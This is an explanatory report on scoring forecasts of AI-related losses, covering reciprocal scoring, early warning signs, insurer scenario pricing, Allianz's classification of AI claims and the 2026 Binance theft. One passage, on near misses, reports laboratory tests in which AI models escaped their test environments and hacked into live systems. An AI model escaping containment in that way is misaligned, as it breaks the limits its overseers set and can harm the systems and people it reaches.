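Simulated worlds can contain as many billion-dollar losses as their designers want, which avoids the shortage of real ones but makes the test less realistic. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose training exercises in such worlds, where forecasters could practise with probabilities below 1%. Nobody knows whether this practice would also improve their judgments of real AI disasters.

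### Predicting the other forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock are more hopeful about reciprocal scoring, which uses other people's answers in place of the missing outcome. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can score these predictions within days, even if the question concerns a pandemic 25 years away.

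The proposal rests on the hope that thoughtful forecasters will see the truth as the best guide to what other thoughtful forecasters will say. If everyone reasons this way, honest reports are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer. But there are other equilibria. If both teams expect an answer of 1 in 400,000, everybody who gives that answer gets a perfect score, even if the truth is 1 in 4,000. Forecasters could also agree on answers in advance or settle on an easy guess. The proposal includes ground rules to make those strategies impractical, such as keeping the teams separate.

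The method also penalizes forecasters for reporting something the others have missed. If a forecaster has good evidence that losses above $1 billion are ten times as likely as people think, but can't share it with the other team, reporting the higher number would lower the forecaster's score. The median also hides minority views. If 40% of a team put the chance of a disaster at 10% and the other 60% put it at 0.1%, the median is 0.1%.

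The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and also paid prizes for good written explanations. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Reciprocal scoring can't determine which group is closer to the truth. Someone who predicted both medians exactly would earn a perfect score without having any opinion about AI. The method also gives people a reason to stay close to published numbers. The tournament's materials on AI risk listed earlier estimates, several of them 5%, and a forecaster who expects others to start from those numbers can improve their score by starting there too.

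The main evidence for reciprocal scoring is that people who predict other forecasters well also tend to predict events well, at least on questions that resolve soon. This is a good reason to use reciprocal scores when choosing forecasters, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts about 2100, because no one has been able to check whether the correlation holds that far ahead. The scores were proposed as a "silver standard", credible only if they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict measurable events.

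### Scoring nearer events

Scorers can also use earlier events that may point towards the disaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest groups of early warning signs, each strongly linked to the long-run outcome and overlapping little with the others. For example, in 2015 experts nominated three early signs for a scenario in which rapid AI progress severely disrupts white-collar work by 2040.

For damages, the obvious early signs are smaller losses. In the Pareto example, about 25 losses a year exceed $10 million, while a forecaster who reports an index of 2 expects four. One year of data would be enough to detect that error. But the forecaster who switches to an index of 3 above $1 billion also expects 25, so the count can't be used to detect that mistake.

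Near misses are another possible sign. Hinton reports that Allianz's study of AI losses mentions laboratory tests in which models escaped their test environments and hacked into live systems. A forecaster could predict how often such incidents will happen next year, and a scorer could check the prediction.

The link between an early sign and a catastrophe is hard to test. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance over the next ten years, and that an early sign appears 60% of the time before a catastrophe and 30% of the time otherwise. If the sign appears, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 2%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Early results can show whether a forecaster was right that the sign had about a 30% chance of appearing, but not whether it is twice as common before catastrophes, which can be checked only after catastrophes have happened.

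Early results can also mislead about which forecasters are more accurate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert said $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably cost $60 million or more to train. That favours the experts on this question, but a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the quantity passes it, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Early comparisons therefore tend to favour people who predict fast growth. The cost of a training run is also only loosely related to the chance of extinction.

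### Pricing a disaster that someone has written down

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. The US government's terrorism insurance programme asks them to do this for invented attacks described in detail. Its 2024 exercise, which Carpenter and colleagues quote, describes a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 from a named street corner in Atlanta, and gives the time, the wind direction and the area the cloud covers. Insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical costs.

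Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeating process for estimating the risks of advanced AI. One team writes detailed disaster scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. Their model divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing new scenarios moves disasters out of the last group so that underwriters can estimate them.

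They recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, working on several kinds of risk in parallel, and describing causes and possible countermeasures in depth. Independence seems the most important, since people who have spent weeks developing a disaster scenario may not judge its likelihood well.

The table shows the arithmetic with three invented scenarios and invented numbers.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
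|---|---|---|---|
| A defect in a popular model disrupts thousands of companies | 1 in 50 | $5 billion | $100 million |
| An AI-run attack stops a national payment system | 1 in 500 | $200 billion | $400 million |
| Terrorists use AI to cause a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | $5 trillion | $500 million |

The total is $1 billion a year, while an estimate based on a record without such events would be zero. But half of the total comes from the pandemic, whose probability is the hardest to check. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the total is $5.5 billion a year.

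Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that their process can give better estimates than relying on past events alone. The result comes from a model and depends on underwriters giving sensible probabilities for events without precedent. They acknowledge that the process can't remove the deep uncertainty about risks nobody has thought of. Leaving out those risks makes the total too low.

Detail can instead make a disaster seem more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood in North America would drown over 1,000 people, and others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. People gave the earthquake story the higher probability, even though any flood it caused in California would also be a flood in North America. Carpenter and colleagues hope that detailed scenarios will also restrain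 excessive pessimism, because they make implausible steps easier to see. That might be true for professional underwriters, but someone would have to test it, for example by giving one group a detailed scenario and another a short summary.

Scorers can test parts of these forecasts before a disaster happens. If many underwriters price the same scenario separately and their answers differ widely, at least some of them are badly wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since they may use the same commercial model. If a smaller version of a scenario happens, such as an outage at one AI provider, the scorer can compare the real costs with what each underwriter's method would have predicted. This tests the estimated cost of an event, but its probability remains largely a matter of judgement.

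### Losses under other headings

All of these methods still assume that once a disaster happens, people will know how much it cost and whether AI was responsible, but evidence from insurers suggests otherwise. Allianz's customers and other businesses ranked AI second among the world's business risks in 2026, up from tenth in 2025. Yet AI would not be among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses in current claims data, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), which carries the insurer's November press release.

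Allianz thinks that much of this gap comes from how insurers classify claims. Its report sorts AI losses into four kinds:

- Direct losses, where an AI system's own error causes the harm.
- Related losses, where AI matters but the loss comes from something like a company's false statements about its AI.
- Accelerated losses, where AI helps criminals.
- Dependency losses, where something else fails and a company's reliance on AI makes the damage worse.

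In one of Allianz's cases, an outage hit the supply chain platform on which a large retailer also ran its AI tools for inventory and warehouses. Distribution centres went back to paper and picked the wrong products. Hinton reports that Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, thinks dependence on AI contributed more to losses like this than the original failure did. Counting only losses caused by AI would exclude this case, but also counting losses from dependence on AI would attribute most of its cost to AI.

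Other cases fall into what Allianz's *AI Risk* calls a "grey area", which includes phishing and malware, where investigators increasingly assume that criminals used AI but often can't confirm it. Some losses fall on policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* calls this silent cover and reports that some insurers are now adding explicit AI wording. Recorded AI losses may then rise simply because claims are labelled differently.

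Daum calls confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". This is worth taking seriously because Allianz has seen the claims, but Allianz also sells insurance against such losses, and the press release doesn't estimate what share of losses is hidden.

Insured losses leave out part of the damage even when the label is right. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Insurance also didn't cover all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A record of insured losses resembles the capped forecaster because it stops at the amount insurers agreed to pay.

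### A score rewards the recorded figure

A scoring rule can only compare a forecast with the recorded loss. Under any strictly proper score, a forecaster therefore gets the best average score by reporting H, the distribution of recorded losses. A forecaster who correctly reports the distribution of true damage scores worse on average if that distribution differs from H.

How far H differs from the truth depends on which losses go unrecorded. If every loss has the same chance of being recorded, the distribution of loss per recorded incident is correct and only the yearly total is too low. But large losses probably attract more attention. Suppose that in the Pareto example a $1 million loss has a 10% chance of being recorded, and the chance doubles each time the loss grows tenfold, until it reaches 100% at about $2 billion.

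| | True damage | Recorded damage |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 400 | 53 |
| Average per incident | $6 million | $20 million |
| Total per year | $2.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Tail index below $2 billion | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The average recorded incident is larger than the true average, but the recorded yearly total is too low. Under the log score, a forecaster who reports the true tail index of 1.2 scores about 0.046 worse per recorded incident than one who reports 0.9. An analyst could also mistake the recorded pattern for evidence that expected damage is infinite. If companies instead settled their largest cases in secret, the record would understate the tail.

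### The Binance theft

Even the size of a famous loss can be uncertain. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, though TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* puts the theft at $6.7 billion. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reports that cryptocurrency platforms froze $2.7 billion of the stolen funds, and that the US Justice Department obtained court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of that amount.

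The damage could therefore be $6.3 billion or $6.7 billion before recoveries, or $3.6 billion if Binance gets all the frozen money back. The final figure may not be known for years, because a judge typically decides who has a legitimate claim to recovered funds (Associated Press, *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency*, 2026).

AI's part in the theft is harder to settle. In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, the head of a security company, says the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools on 20 October to help them reach two more engineers' computers. The rest of the attack relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and a malicious file, and Segal says "None of it required a model".

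Others see a larger role for AI. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive them. This is about the hackers' general practice, so it is weaker evidence about this theft. Greig adds that the FBI did not know whether a separate North Korean scheme, which sometimes used deepfake videos, had played a part.

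In the Pareto example, losses in a year without a billion-dollar incident average $1.8 billion in total. Counting the Binance theft as an AI incident would raise that total to $8.1 billion and give the capped forecaster an infinite penalty under the log score. Because the penalty would depend on whether the scorer counted the theft, forecasters would be predicting that ruling as much as the damage.

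Some results would be similar however the dispute was settled. If 400 incidents gave an estimated tail index of 1.20, adding a $6.3 billion loss would lower the estimate only to 1.17. Under the log score, rankings of forecasters who give some probability to losses of every size would also change little, but rankings on expected damage could reverse.

### What question wording can fix

Much of this uncertainty is avoidable if the question states in advance:

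- which source's figure counts, and on what date the scorer will read it
- whether the figure is before or after recoveries
- whether it covers insured losses, all losses to the company, or harm to others as well
- which kinds of AI involvement count, perhaps using Allianz's four categories
- who decides if sources disagree

Platforms could also ask the same question twice, once for losses that AI directly caused and once for all four categories. If a forecaster answered $500 million to the first and $5 billion to the second, the gap would show how much depends on classification. A dispute like the one about Binance would affect only the broader question.

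Forecasts of losses that emerge slowly need more than one resolution date. Investors filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in the US in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, and their final cost may not be known for years. A platform could score forecasts of total losses from 2026 against the figure known at the end of 2027, and score separate forecasts against the figure known at the end of 2031. Each score would be proper for its own figure. Using only the earlier date would reward people for ignoring lawsuits that hadn't settled by then.

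Paying for investigations can reveal some hidden losses, which wording alone cannot do. In the Pareto example, a platform could investigate all of the roughly 25 claims a year above $10 million and a random one in 20 of the smaller ones, or about 44 in total. Counting each sampled small claim 20 times would exactly offset its smaller chance of being chosen, so the average score would equal, in expectation, the score from investigating every claim, and the score would remain proper. The investigators would still miss losses that victims never reported, and they might disagree about AI's role, as the experts on Binance did.
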